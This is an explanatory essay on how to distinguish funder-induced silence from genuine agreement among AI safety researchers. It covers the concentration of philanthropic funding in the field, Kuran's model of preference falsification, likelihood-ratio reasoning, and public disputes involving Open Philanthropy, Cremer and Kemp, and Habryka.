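# How to tell funder-induced silence from real agreement in AI safety

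## Who pays for AI safety research, and why silence is hard to interpret

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, either because people misuse it or because it acts in ways its makers cannot control. AI companies employ some of the researchers, and governments fund others. But many independent research groups, training programmes and policy organisations depend on philanthropy, and most of the philanthropic money comes from one couple, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna.

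People who depend on that money rarely criticise its source in public. They may be afraid of losing funds, as critics of the field claimed in 2021, or they may think the funder is broadly right. The difference matters because frightened people may be withholding objections that the funder ought to hear, whereas agreement among well-informed people is at least mild evidence that the funder has judged well.

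### Where the money comes from

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of grants from the funding platform Manifund, lists 232 grants worth $409 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, as of its 1 November 2026 version. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. No other funder in the digest gave more than $60 million that year. Funders are generally expected to give much more in 2026, but the evidence for these expectations varies greatly in quality.

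| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Statement by a senior member of staff |
| OpenAI Foundation (nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI) | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate; no public list of grants |
| Longview Philanthropy (adviser to donors) | $60M | $200M | Hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic (Swiss nonprofit) | $30M | $100M | Stated ceiling for all its causes |
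| Astralis Foundation (pools money from several countries) | not given | $100M | Job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Published recommendations, main round only |
| Lightcone Commons (new joint funding round) | $0 | $45M | Its own forecast for the first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | Private communication |

Five smaller funders in the digest each expect to give $20 million or less in 2026. Including them, the 2025 figures total roughly $566 million, of which Coefficient Giving accounts for 72 per cent. Its share of expected 2026 giving falls to about 54 per cent, or 62 per cent without the OpenAI Foundation's estimated $250 million. A little of the money is counted twice because some funders pass on grants they received from others.

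The $409 million is approximate. It is the sum of the public grant lists for Coefficient Giving's AI fund ($324.3 million) and a second fund for global catastrophic risks ($85.0 million), and some of the second fund's money may have gone to risks other than AI. The public lists also omit some grants. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the organisation committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding alone, up from $168 million in 2024. The 2025 figure is more than the public list shows for the whole AI fund.

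For 2026, the same post, from September, forecasts over $1 billion, with $352 million committed in August. In the spring, Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants there, expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, with more from other donors (*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, 2026). The figure is a forecast by the organisation that will spend the money, though it had already committed a good part of the total by September.

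Counting funders by name overstates how many independent sources of money the field has. The Survival and Flourishing Fund long distributed the money of one donor, the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn. In its 2026 main round, Moskovitz supplied $29.03 million of the $63.13 million recommended. Moskovitz is also among the first backers of Lightcone Commons. BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers and makes small grants, received $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025 and took over Coefficient Giving's career-transition grants in September 2026. A young researcher on a BlueDot grant may therefore depend indirectly on Coefficient Giving without appearing in its lists.

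Funding was already concentrated in 2024, when a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* that the couple's foundation provided more than half of all philanthropic AI safety money. The concentration may not last. Smith (2026) reports an estimate in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If even a small part of that reaches AI safety, offending one funder will matter less than it does now.

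### Donor, grantmaker and grantee

Moskovitz and Tuna give through a foundation called Good Ventures. It has no staff of its own, as Tuna explains in an interview in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Instead of hiring a team, the couple worked with the charity evaluator GiveWell to create the project that became Open Philanthropy and then Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving describes its role for the foundation as "outsourced foundation staff" in *Who We Are*.

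A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving usually seeks out a promising group, though some groups apply. The grantmaker investigates, and a typical grant then needs the active approval of only one other person. Coefficient Giving recommends the grant, and a legal entity, often Good Ventures, pays it. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists the donors, Tuna and Moskovitz, on both of its governing boards, with Tuna as chair of each.

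A donor and its grantmaker can still want different things. In 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of sub-causes. That November, Muehlhauser described another difference in *lukeprog's quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that Good Ventures did not see itself as the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, though his own team kept looking for such work and recommending it to other donors. A researcher who worries about giving offence therefore has to consider both the grantmaker who reads the proposal and the donor who provides the money.

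People disagree about how much the grantmaker depends on the couple. In the same exchange, Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, guessed that Good Ventures supplied about 95 per cent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue. Later figures support Muehlhauser if all dollars are counted equally. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports over $100 million from other donors in 2024, around 15 per cent of that year's total, and Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports over $200 million out of a little more than $1 billion in 2025. But Habryka was discounting money that those donors would have given anyway, and nobody has published that number. These totals also cover every cause, including global health and farm animals, so they do not give the split for AI safety.

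In 2024 the grantmaker itself, then called Open Philanthropy, described such heavy reliance on one funder as a "structural risk". It was worried about the stability of the funding and made no claim about candour. A year later Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) added that other donors could correct its blind spots, and that many of its top grantees wanted less than half of their money to come from any single source. This is hard to arrange, and Muehlhauser's 2026 post gives the scarcity of other money as one reason good organisations still have gaps in their budgets.

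### What chilling requires

Chilling here means that people keep a view to themselves because they expect a funder to penalize them for it. The term comes from law. *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* traces the leading account to Frederick Schauer, who in 1978 described a chilling effect as, at its core, an act of deterrence bound up with fear, risk and uncertainty. Grantees can be afraid to criticize a funder who has never threatened or punished anyone, and even one who would welcome the criticism.

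Genuine agreement means that a person's public and private views match, and that the person would say the same if no money were at stake. Someone who has come to believe whatever is convenient meets the first condition but may not meet the second. This definition does not depend on how the person arrived at the view.

Funder influence and real agreement also don't explain every silence. Many researchers have no opinion about grantmaking strategy, or no time to write one down. Others dislike public argument and would avoid it no matter who funded them.

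Chilling requires four conditions: the funder has a preference about what people say or work on, researchers perceive that preference, they expect to suffer if they go against it, and they change what they say as a result. The exchange between Muehlhauser and Habryka illustrates how each condition can be met or fail.

Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had a preference about right-of-centre policy work, but it was narrower than another commenter had thought. The commenter had described an aversion to anything even slightly right of centre, and Muehlhauser replied that the real boundaries, though fuzzy, were a long way from that. People who believed the broader version could have dropped projects that the foundation would have been willing to fund. In the extreme case, the preference exists only in the researcher's mind. The definition still applies because the researcher still holds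 back, but anyone who starts from what the funder really wants will look for the cause of the silence in the wrong place.

Habryka agreed that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with its critics. His "honest best guess" was that this was much less true of Good Ventures, and that public criticism of the foundation or of Moskovitz could well affect whether a recommended grant went through. This is good evidence that at least one well-connected person believed criticism could put a grant at risk, but weak evidence that he was right. It is no evidence that he changed what he said, because he published the guess under his own name. The exchange doesn't show whether other people who shared his belief kept quiet.

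Research on online surveillance makes it plausible that expecting bad consequences leads people to stay silent. Daoust Braun and colleagues (2026) surveyed people about communicating online while companies and governments collect their data. Those who expected bad consequences tended to hold back more, and this association was no weaker among people with stronger motives for communicating. The association does not prove that the expectation causes the silence, and a grantee facing one known funder is in a different position from an internet user facing many unseen observers.

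### One silence, two explanations

Suppose a researcher named Lena runs a small group on $1 million a year, $800,000 of it from Coefficient Giving. In March the grantmaker announces that it will favour one line of research over another. Over the next year Lena publishes three papers and a dozen forum posts, and none mentions the decision.

A grantee who says nothing about a decision may think it is a serious mistake. Suppose she wrote two pages saying so, then deleted them because her $800,000 grant was due for renewal in June. She thought publishing was very unlikely to lose her the grant, but even a small chance of that, say 2 per cent, is an expected loss of $16,000, and she stood to gain almost nothing by publishing. She could reason this way even if no critic had ever lost a grant. If everyone in her position does the same, there will be few public critics, and so few cases that could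 show whether critics lose their grants.

Or perhaps Lena read the announcement, found the reasoning sound and went back to work. Her papers and posts are the same in either case. Asking her may not help, because if she deleted the draft out of fear of the funder, she has much the same reason to tell an interviewer that she agrees. The draft and what she told friends at the time would distinguish the two cases, and what she writes once a university pays her salary might too.

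### Evidence that nobody made for the purpose

Traces of this kind are naturally occurring evidence, meaning records that nobody produced to test whether funders silence people. They include grant lists, farewell posts by people changing jobs, old comment threads, publication records and private letters that later become public. Their advantage over a survey is that the writer was not answering the question and had no reason to shape the answer. Funders can still influence these records, because a cautious grantee will also be cautious in what they post.

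Such records are also incomplete, and their gaps can be mistaken for findings. Coefficient Giving's chief executive said its technical safety team made more than 200 grants in 2025, but Manifund found only 189 on the public list for the entire AI fund. The organisation's largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million to a new research group called Resolution, is also missing from the list. Listings change over time as well. The 2025 total for the catastrophic-risks fund fell from $97.0 million in mid-September 2026 to $85.0 million a month later. A missing entry therefore doesn't prove that a grant ended, and anyone counting grants should first save a dated copy of the list.

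Publishing habits can change for practical reasons. In its early years, Open Philanthropy published notes from nearly every conversation it had with experts, but this practice did not scale as the organisation grew, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). A researcher who compared 2015 with 2025 would find far less frank discussion on the record, but fear would not explain all of the decline.

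Genuine remarks can become misleading evidence when an interested party selects them. When some readers doubted that people with Open Philanthropy money criticised AI companies, Muehlhauser posted examples that a colleague had collected. The remarks occurred naturally, but the colleague had gone looking for critics to answer the doubt. The collection also included two journalists from a publication that Open Philanthropy had never funded, an error Muehlhauser corrected when Habryka queried it. And the examples were of criticism of AI companies, which a grantee can offer freely while saying nothing about the funder. A fairer sample would begin with a full list of grantees and record what each had said about the funder, noting those who had said nothing.

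## Stating what each explanation predicts, and how to weigh the evidence

When one grantee is silent, it may be enough to ask whether she was afraid or agreed with the funder. With several hundred grantees, we also need to ask how they came to hold their views, because there are at least three ways to agree honestly. Grantees may have weighed the funder's arguments and been persuaded, held the same views before they applied, or trusted the funder to know better than they do. Each leaves different evidence in the public record, and some of that evidence looks very much like what fear would produce.

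### Four explanations

Under chilling, some grantees disagree and keep it to themselves. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran modelled how people hide their disagreement with governments they dislike. Everyone in the model has a private preference, the position they would take in a secret ballot, and a public preference, the position they let others see. Kuran calls it preference falsification when the two differ. People choose a public position by weighing the rewards and punishments attached to it against the discomfort of misrepresenting themselves. They ignore its effect on the government, because one person's position has almost none.

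The imaginary grantee Lena would be making a similar calculation if she deleted her criticism to protect her grant. But in Kuran's model everyone publicly backs one side or the other, whereas a grantee can say nothing. Staying silent is probably easier for her than praising a decision she dislikes, so it may take less pressure to silence her.

Agreement by argument means that people say what they think, after examining the reasoning or reaching the same conclusion by their own. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Luke Muehlhauser gave an explanation of this type for why he speaks more cautiously than Eliezer Yudkowsky, a veteran writer on AI risk and a critic of Open Philanthropy. Yudkowsky says that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), everyone dies. Muehlhauser has thought since 2010 that if anyone builds it under anything close to current conditions, everyone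 probably dies or is left with very little power. As Muehlhauser read him, Yudkowsky thought that milder wordings came largely from worry about what one can say in polite company. Muehlhauser replied that the difference had less to do with social pressure than with how confident anyone can reasonably be about poorly understood technologies in unprecedented circumstances.

This is modest evidence, since a person under social pressure could write the same thing. But the account can be checked, because if it is right, Muehlhauser should hedge as much in private as in public, and as much about other unfamiliar technologies as about AI. He also said that his "all-things-considered" view was more agnostic, partly because it gave weight to what many other people thought, so by his own account he relies on both argument and deference.

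Selection can shift the balance of opinion in a field without anyone changing their mind or hiding their views. Holman and Bruner, in *Experimentation by industrial selection*, use the history of medicine and a formal model to argue that industry money can bias a scientific community "without corrupting any particular individual". This requires only that researchers use different methods and that the system rewards merit. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the same could happen with opinions. Suppose 100 researchers state their views candidly, 50 favouring a funder's approach and 50 doubting it, and the funder backs 30 of the supporters and 10 of the doubters. If 90 per cent of funded researchers stay in the field and only 30 per cent of the others can afford to, 33 supporters and 21 doubters remain. Among those still on grants, supporters outnumber doubters by 27 to 9.

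Deference means adopting the funder's view because the funder seems well informed. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how a belief can spread this way in an informational cascade. People who know little about a question treat the apparent beliefs of others as evidence, and each new believer makes the belief look better supported to the next person. In a reputational cascade, by contrast, people say whatever seems to be the accepted view in order to win approval or avoid blame. Chilling is close to a reputational cascade, except that a grant is at stake as well as a person's reputation.

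### What each explanation predicts

Six tests can be run on existing records. The last column of the table marks where selection and chilling lead to the same result.

| Test | Chilling | Agreement by argument | Selection | Deference | Selection and chilling alike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do critics lose their grants? | Often yes, though fear can persist without it | No more often than others doing equally good work | Yes, because the funder prefers the like-minded | As for agreement | **Yes** |
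| Which topics go quiet? | Dissenters speak up less on funder-sensitive topics than on control topics | No such gap | No such gap | No such gap; people repeat the funder's reasons | No |
| What do people say after leaving a funded role? | Criticism rises soon after exit, and older notes contain it | Little change | Little change in any one person; those who come to disagree say so before they go | Slow drift, as leavers hear other views | No |
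| Do funded and unfunded researchers differ? | Funded people criticise less | Little difference among equally informed people | Funded people criticise less | Funded people criticise less if they trust the funder more | **Yes** |
| Does funded work lean toward the funder's view? | Yes, because grantees soften or drop unwelcome results | No more than equally informed work paid for by others | Yes, because the funder chose people who already leaned that way | Yes, and the work borrows the funder's assumptions | **Yes** |
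| Do private and public statements differ? | Private ones are more critical | They match | They match | They match | No |

A control topic is about as hard and interesting as the sensitive topic, but the funder has no known stake in it. That row compares dissenters because people who agree with a decision generally write less about it than people who object, so there can be little writing on a topic simply because nobody minds what the funder did.

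The three marked tests can show that money and opinion are correlated, but not whether anyone is hiding a view, so even a great deal of data from them could not distinguish chilling from selection. The other three tests measure a change or a gap within the same people, which selection alone does not produce.

### Why counting critics is not enough

Let d be the share of grantees who privately disagree with the funder about some decision, and let s be the probability that a dissenter stays silent. The share who dissent in public is then

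p = d(1 − s).

Suppose 5 per cent of grantees criticise the decision. The formula gives that figure if 5 per cent disagree and all of them say so (d = 5%, s = 0), if 25 per cent disagree and four in five of them keep quiet (d = 25%, s = 0.8), or if half disagree and nine in ten of them keep quiet (d = 50%, s = 0.9). Counting critics more carefully doesn't help us tell these cases apart, because there is one equation and two unknowns.

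A confidential ballot could provide a second equation. If 25 per cent of grantees voted against the decision, then s = 1 − 5/25, or 80 per cent. People who leave funded roles might provide a similar figure, if they keep their old views and no longer have any reason to hide them. Each of the six tests is meant to add such an equation, but some also add new unknowns. Suppose 20 per cent of unfunded researchers criticise the decision in public, compared with 5 per cent of funded ones. If private dissent is equally common in both groups, and unfunded people never hold back, then 75 per cent of funded dissenters are silent. But if the funder mostly chose people who agreed with it, funded dissent may be only 5 per cent, with nobody silent. The comparison therefore identifies s only if we have already ruled out selection.

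The formula's s also includes silence that has nothing to do with the funder. Suppose d = 25%, s = 0.8, and 60 per cent of dissenters also stay silent on a control topic. Out of every 100 grantees, 20 are silent dissenters, and 15 of them would have stayed silent anyway. The funder's stake accounts for the other five. If those five had spoken, 10 per cent of grantees would have criticized publicly instead of 5 per cent. That is a large effect, but much smaller than 80 per cent suggests.

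Dissenters also differ in how strongly they object. In Kuran's model, people are more uncomfortable misrepresenting their views the further the public position lies from their private one, so those with mild objections give way first. Suppose 5 of 100 grantees object strongly and 40 per cent of them stay silent, while 20 object mildly and 90 per cent of them stay silent. Three strong critics and two mild ones speak up, so public critics are again 5 per cent of grantees, and most of them object strongly. But 25 grantees object in all, four-fifths of them mildly. A funder who read only the public criticism could wrongly conclude that its opponents were few and extreme.

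The share who stay silent can also change quickly. Kuran assumes that supporting a side becomes more rewarding as more people support it, so a small event can start a rush of people declaring views they already held. A burst of criticism after a funder makes a public mistake would fit this pattern. It would also fit deference. Kuran and Sunstein point out that a belief that spread through imitation rests on little information, so a small shock can overturn it. Telling the two apart would require knowing what the new critics were saying privately before the mistake.

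### How much a result should count

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the result under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. A ratio of 1 means the result favours neither.

Take an invented case in which 20 people leave funded roles and 6 of them publish criticism of the funder within a year. Suppose that under genuine agreement 10 per cent of leavers would turn critical, since some people change their minds, and that under chilling 25 per cent would. If leavers decide independently of one another, the binomial formula gives the chance of exactly 6 critics out of 20. It is about 16.9 per cent under chilling and 0.9 per cent under agreement. The ratio is

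(0.25 / 0.10)⁶ × (0.75 / 0.90)¹⁴ ≈ 19.

The result is 19 times more probable under chilling. The chance that chilling occurred also depends on how likely it was beforehand, and would be 95 per cent only if the two explanations had started out equally likely and there were no others. Someone who gave chilling a 20 per cent chance beforehand should now give it about 83 per cent, and someone who gave it 2 per cent should now give it about 28 per cent.

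The figure of 19 depends heavily on how a few leavers are classified. With these rates, each leaver who moves from the uncritical group to the critical one multiplies the ratio by three. If two of the six posts are complaints about a former manager rather than the funder, four critics remain and the ratio falls to about 2. Anyone reporting such a result should say how many cases were hard to classify.

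The rate expected under agreement matters even more. People often leave jobs unhappy, which makes them more likely to criticise. If grievance alone would lead 15 per cent of leavers to criticise the funder, the ratio drops from 19 to 3.7. At 20 per cent it is 1.5, and at 25 per cent it is exactly 1, so the six critics would not be evidence for or against chilling. Counting them more carefully would not change this. It would help to have a good estimate of how often people criticise a former funder they had no reason to fear, perhaps from leavers in another field, or evidence that distinguishes doubts people already held from anger about leaving, such as a critical draft written long before the person left.

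### Tests that share a cause

Suppose the 20 leavers' private messages become public and give a ratio of 5 in favour of chilling. We can multiply this by the earlier ratio of 19 to get 95 only if, under each explanation, knowing the first result would not help anyone predict the second. If the same six people wrote the public criticism and the angry messages, and all six were angry about one rejected proposal, the messages add almost no new evidence.

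This mistake is easy to make in AI safety. A researcher in one of the sub-causes that Good Ventures dropped in 2024 could have lost a grant, left the field and complained in public. That person could then count three times, as a critic who lost a grant, as someone who became critical after leaving, and as an unfunded researcher with harsher views than funded ones. The three tests would appear to support each other, even though a single budget decision led to all three results.

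The same reasoning applies to counting opinions. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, discusses Alvin Goldman's test, which amounts to a likelihood ratio. A second expert's agreement adds support only to the extent that the expert would be more likely to agree if the claim were true than if it were false. If a group blindly follows a guru, its agreement is no stronger evidence than the guru's opinion alone. Someone who thinks critically about a claim before accepting it is partly independent, so their agreement adds some support. Likewise, evidence with a partly shared cause should be partly discounted, and someone who can't tell by how much can include only the strongest result in the multiplication.

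### Writing the predictions down first

Someone who believes that a funder is silencing people could say that six of them became critical after leaving funded work because they were finally free to speak, or that none did because they might need the funder again and were still afraid. If that person would count either outcome as support, then what people say after leaving can't test the explanation.

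Kuran found this habit among historians of revolutions. Once a revolution has exposed hidden conflicts, almost any writer can fit them to almost any theory. Marxist historians of 1917 noticed the many strikes of the preceding decades and inferred that worker revolt had been growing, but they tended to overlook that strikes were far rarer in the final decade before the revolution than in the decade before that. In experiments that Kuran cites, even people who had been warned about hindsight bias overestimated what they and others could have known in advance.

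Before reading any posts, researchers should write down which leavers they will include, how long after exit they will follow them, what counts as criticism of the funder, and what rate of criticism each explanation predicts. They should also name a result that would count against funder-induced silence. It helps if the person who classifies the posts doesn't know who was funded.

Hindsight can also distort leavers' accounts. Kuran observes that after a revolution it becomes prudent to exaggerate one's part in it, and many people say they lost faith in the old order earlier than they did. A researcher who joins a group of critics may have a similar motive to say they always had doubts. Kuran admires Alexis de Tocqueville's history of the French Revolution partly because it relies almost entirely on documents from before the event, such as minutes of assemblies and confidential government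 files. Similarly, an email or draft that a grantee wrote while on the grant deserves more weight than a later recollection of the same opinion.

### When finding nothing counts

Finding no critics among the leavers is also evidence, and its strength depends on the sample size. At the same rates as before, 0 critics out of 20 would favour agreement over chilling by about 38 to 1. But 0 out of 3 would favour it by only 1.7 to 1, because a sample that small would often contain no critics even under chilling.

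The search has to be able to find critical remarks where they exist. If half of them appear in private channels that the researcher can't read, the ratio falls from 38 to about 5. If leavers still hope for another grant, or work for someone who does, chilling also predicts few critics, so the ratio moves closer to 1.

A lack of threats is particularly weak evidence against chilling. Kuran and Sunstein describe an official who privately considers a waste spill harmless but, without anyone pressing her, shades what she says in case the public later decides that the spill was dangerous. They call this "reputational insurance". A grantee can likewise guard against a funder's future reaction, so finding no threats in the funder's emails should barely lower anyone's estimate of chilling. Chilling would be hard to defend, however, if a large set of candid messages among grantees contained no complaints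 about the funder, because private messages are where hidden complaints should appear.

### Why mixtures are likelier than pure cases

A single explanation is unlikely to account for a whole field. Kuran and Sunstein think purely informational cascades are rare, because social pressure is rarely negligible. They also think a purely reputational account is unrealistic, since most people weigh their standing against a wish to be truthful. They add that a rich or powerful person's opinion exerts more pressure than a poor person's, and that people may also presume the powerful know more. A dominant funder's size could therefore increase both chilling and deference.

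Silence can also produce real agreement. Suppose a few senior researchers have serious objections to a funder's strategy but keep quiet. Newcomers hear no objections from people who ought to know, and sincerely conclude that the strategy is sound. Later tests would find that the newcomers' public and private views match and do not change after they leave. These tests would correctly show that the newcomers agree, but not that their agreement rests on other people's silence. So it is worth asking when and how people formed their opinions, as well as what those opinions are.

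Once we allow that some grantees are silent because they agree and others because they are afraid, the useful question is how much chilling there is. If 90 of 100 grantees honestly agree with a decision, 5 disagree openly, and 5 disagree but are afraid to say so, then 95 raise no objection. A defender of the funder can truthfully say that nearly all the silence is honest, because 90 of those 95 agree, but a critic can truthfully say that fear hides half the dissent, because 5 of the 10 who disagree stay silent. The share of dissent that is hidden matters more to a funder who wants to hear objections, while the share of silence that is honest matters more to an outsider wondering whether the field is being honest.

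### What honest agreement is worth

Ruling out chilling would show that people mean what they say, but not that they are right. Miller argues that an outsider can infer from a consensus that its members know something only when knowledge is the best explanation of the consensus. This is likely when three conditions are all met, each a matter of degree: the members share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by what they agree on, different lines of evidence appear to support the conclusion, and the members are socially diverse.

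People can agree on vague wording without meaning the same thing by it. Miller cites an analysis of the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, where countries endorsed a common text with key terms that each country could interpret in its own way. Similarly, grantees who all call a funder's strategy "broadly reasonable" may have different strategies in mind.

To show why diversity matters, Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, supported by several kinds of study that all seem sound. We then learn that tobacco companies funded all of them, directly or indirectly. Knowledge is no longer the best explanation of the consensus, even though nobody has found an error in any study. Unlike a tobacco company, a large philanthropic funder has no product to protect. That difference is important, but the point about shared money still applies to a field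 that depends so heavily on one funder. Agreement with that funder's strategy would be more informative if it included many well-informed people paid by someone else.

Different funders do not fully guard against false agreement, because separate biases can favour the same conclusion. Miller recounts that for about thirty years doctors wrongly believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. A prominent scientist seemed to have refuted the rival theory that bacteria were responsible, and the theory also seemed implausible given the physiology accepted at the time. Drug companies, meanwhile, had little interest in a condition that one course of antibiotics could cure. In AI safety, a company's researchers could favour a research programme because it helps to sell products, while a foundation's grantees could favour the same programme because it wins grants.

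Judged by these conditions, the three honest explanations support the shared conclusion to different degrees. Agreement by argument adds real support, especially if people used different evidence. Deference mostly repeats the funder's judgement, and selection mostly reflects whom the funder chose. Miller stresses that a consensus can fail these conditions and still be correct. Such a consensus gives outsiders no extra reason to believe the conclusion, so they have to examine the funder's arguments themselves.

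## Checking whether critics lose their grants

One way to find out whether researchers have reason to fear a funder is to look at what happened to its critics. The test lists the grantees who criticised the funder in public and when each first did so, then compares their later funding with that of grantees who did similar work for similar sums and did not criticise it. The dates matter because people often complain after losing a grant, and criticism that came after the loss can't have caused it.

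Suppose 200 grants are up for renewal, and 20 of the recipients have criticised the funder. It renews 12 of the critics' grants (60 per cent) and 144 of the other 180 (80 per cent). If critics really had the same 80 per cent chance as everyone else, they would do this badly only about 3 per cent of the time, so the gap looks like punishment. But suppose the funder was also leaving one area of research:

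| | Critics renewed | Others renewed |
|---|---|---|
| Area the funder is leaving | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| All other areas | 8 of 10 | 140 of 170 |
| Total | 12 of 20 | 144 of 180 |

Within each area, critics keep their grants about as often as everyone else. Critics lose grants more often overall because half of them work in the area the funder is leaving, compared with one in eighteen of the others.

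However, splitting the figures by area can hide punishment. If the funder left an area partly because it was tired of arguing with the people in it, comparing critics only with others in the same area removes the effect we are looking for.

### Why neither result settles the matter

A funder may be silencing its grantees even if no critic has lost a grant. Grantees can fear a punishment that never comes, and the critics who do speak up may be the ones with the least to fear. Suppose 100 grantees disagree with a funder. Ten are so valuable that each would run only a 5 per cent risk of losing a grant by criticising it, while the other 90 would each run a 30 per cent risk. If everyone knows roughly how much risk they face, only the ten speak, and there is about a 60 per cent chance that none of them loses a grant, even though the other 90 judged their own risk correctly.

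A clean record is even weaker evidence when the numbers are small. In the table, 8 of the 10 critics outside the shrinking area kept their grants. If critics had the usual 80 per cent chance of renewal, that result would be only about 2.5 times as likely as if criticism cut their chance to 60 per cent.

A lost grant is weak evidence too, because most applications fail. Luke Muehlhauser wrote in 2024 that Open Philanthropy declined the vast majority of the opportunities it came across, often because it was the wrong funder for them or had other priorities that quarter. He added that most of the guesses he had heard about its reasons were wrong. He has an interest in that being true, but if a funder turns down nine in ten new applicants, about nine in ten critics who apply will be rejected even if their criticism has no effect on the decision.

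Some organisations that seem to have lost their grants didn't want them. In 2024 Oliver Habryka listed organisations that, as far as he could tell, no longer received Open Philanthropy's money. He included the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, but explained that it had mostly been avoiding the money because of conflicts of interest. Muehlhauser later said that Open Philanthropy had funded the centre before and would do so again if it had a use for the money. Someone working only from the public grant list could easily have concluded that Open Philanthropy had cut off the centre's funding.

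A funder or employer that turns people down because it prefers those who share its views can give critics a real reason for caution, even if it doesn't mean to punish them for speaking. One critic of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, described applying for a job at an organisation committed to that view. The organisation immediately rejected the application and explained that it did so because the applicant didn't accept longtermism. The critic thought this was perfectly fair, but had previously dismissed other people's fear of speaking out as irrational, and now thought that fear was more justified than it had seemed.

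### The fears that Cremer and Kemp reported

The best-known complaint about funding and criticism in this field dates from 2021. Carla Zoe Cremer, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had written a paper criticising the dominant approach to studying threats to humanity's survival. They reported on the Effective Altruism Forum that some early readers, often senior scholars, had tried to prevent its publication, largely for fear of offending funders. These readers said privately that criticising central figures in the effective altruism movement could cut people off from funders such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp added that they didn't know whether the fear was warranted.

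A commenter found it inconceivable that one paper would end the Future of Humanity Institute's Open Philanthropy funding, because the institute had dozens of researchers and a steady flow of new grants. Kemp's centre did not appear in Open Philanthropy's grants database, so it had no grant to lose. The commenter had worked for three years at the Centre for Effective Altruism, had heard many private conversations among leaders and funders, and had looked hard for a documented case of retaliation without finding one. The commenter also disclosed being about to start a job at Open Philanthropy.

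The search is some evidence, because the commenter was well placed to hear about retaliation, though frightened people may not confide in an insider. The grants are weaker evidence. Open Philanthropy made them before the paper came out, so they show what it thought of the institute, not how it responds to criticism. An institute can also keep its funding while one of its researchers finds it harder to get the next job.

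One of the paper's two authors largely agreed with the commenter. They had asked the senior scholars for evidence and found the answers unconvincing, and the author's dealings with Open Philanthropy's staff suggested the opposite of what the scholars feared. But the author thought the debate was missing the point, because even if Open Philanthropy behaved well, some people further down the hierarchy with influence over junior researchers' money and jobs believed it would retaliate and acted on that belief.

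Grant records could not reveal chilling of this kind. The report is second-hand, and Cremer and Kemp withheld the scholars' names, so nobody can tell how many there were. The report is more credible because it comes from people who weren't trying to show that Open Philanthropy punishes critics. Another commenter suggested, without evidence, that a senior colleague who dislikes a paper may find it easier to mention the funders than to admit disliking it. In that case the scholars would have been citing a fear they did not strongly feel.

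### Funding people who disagree

Open Philanthropy answered the charge of intolerance by pointing to its grantees. Muehlhauser wrote in 2024 that it had funded hundreds of people who had major disagreements with fundamental premises of its work on global catastrophes, including the premise that AI could cause one.

If that is accurate, it is good evidence against strict selection on those premises. It is weaker evidence about how the funder treats critics, because a researcher who doubts that AI is dangerous may have no complaint about the funder and may never have mentioned the doubt in public. Muehlhauser linked to one example, gave no list, and did not say how many people Open Philanthropy had funded in total, so nobody else can compare how dissenters and others fared.

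Habryka replied that this tolerance was real at Open Philanthropy but much weaker at Good Ventures. He thought that criticising Open Philanthropy also made money from Good Ventures less likely, but far less so than criticising Good Ventures itself or Dustin Moskovitz. If he is right, the test should count the two groups of critics separately, because combining them would understate the risk of criticising Good Ventures or Moskovitz. Suppose 30 people criticise Open Philanthropy and 24 keep their grants, while 10 criticise Good Ventures or Moskovitz and 5 keep theirs. The combined renewal rate is 72.5 per cent, not far below the usual 80, although half of the second group lost their grants.

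The public record also makes it hard to tell who turned a critic down. Open Philanthropy advised more than 20 other philanthropists in 2024, so a critic whom Good Ventures refused could still get a grant from one of them on Open Philanthropy's advice. If a critic got no grant, either Open Philanthropy or the donors it advised could have rejected them.

### Lightcone Infrastructure

Habryka himself has the longest public record of a critic's dealings with these funders. His organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, runs LessWrong and a conference campus called Lighthaven. In 2023 it also ran a programme, Lightspeed Grants, which according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $9.62 million in grants. Habryka wanted the programme to attract donors besides Jaan Tallinn, and asked Open Philanthropy to help with development and running costs.

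By Habryka's account, Open Philanthropy kept him waiting six months and then told him it would fund only LessWrong. It had never asked how much the other work would cost, and he guessed that it had dismissed the idea early. He said the refusal was a large part of why he stopped working on Lightspeed. But he also said the decision wasn't crazy, since Tallinn was arguably better placed to pay, and he did not attribute it to anything he had said in public.

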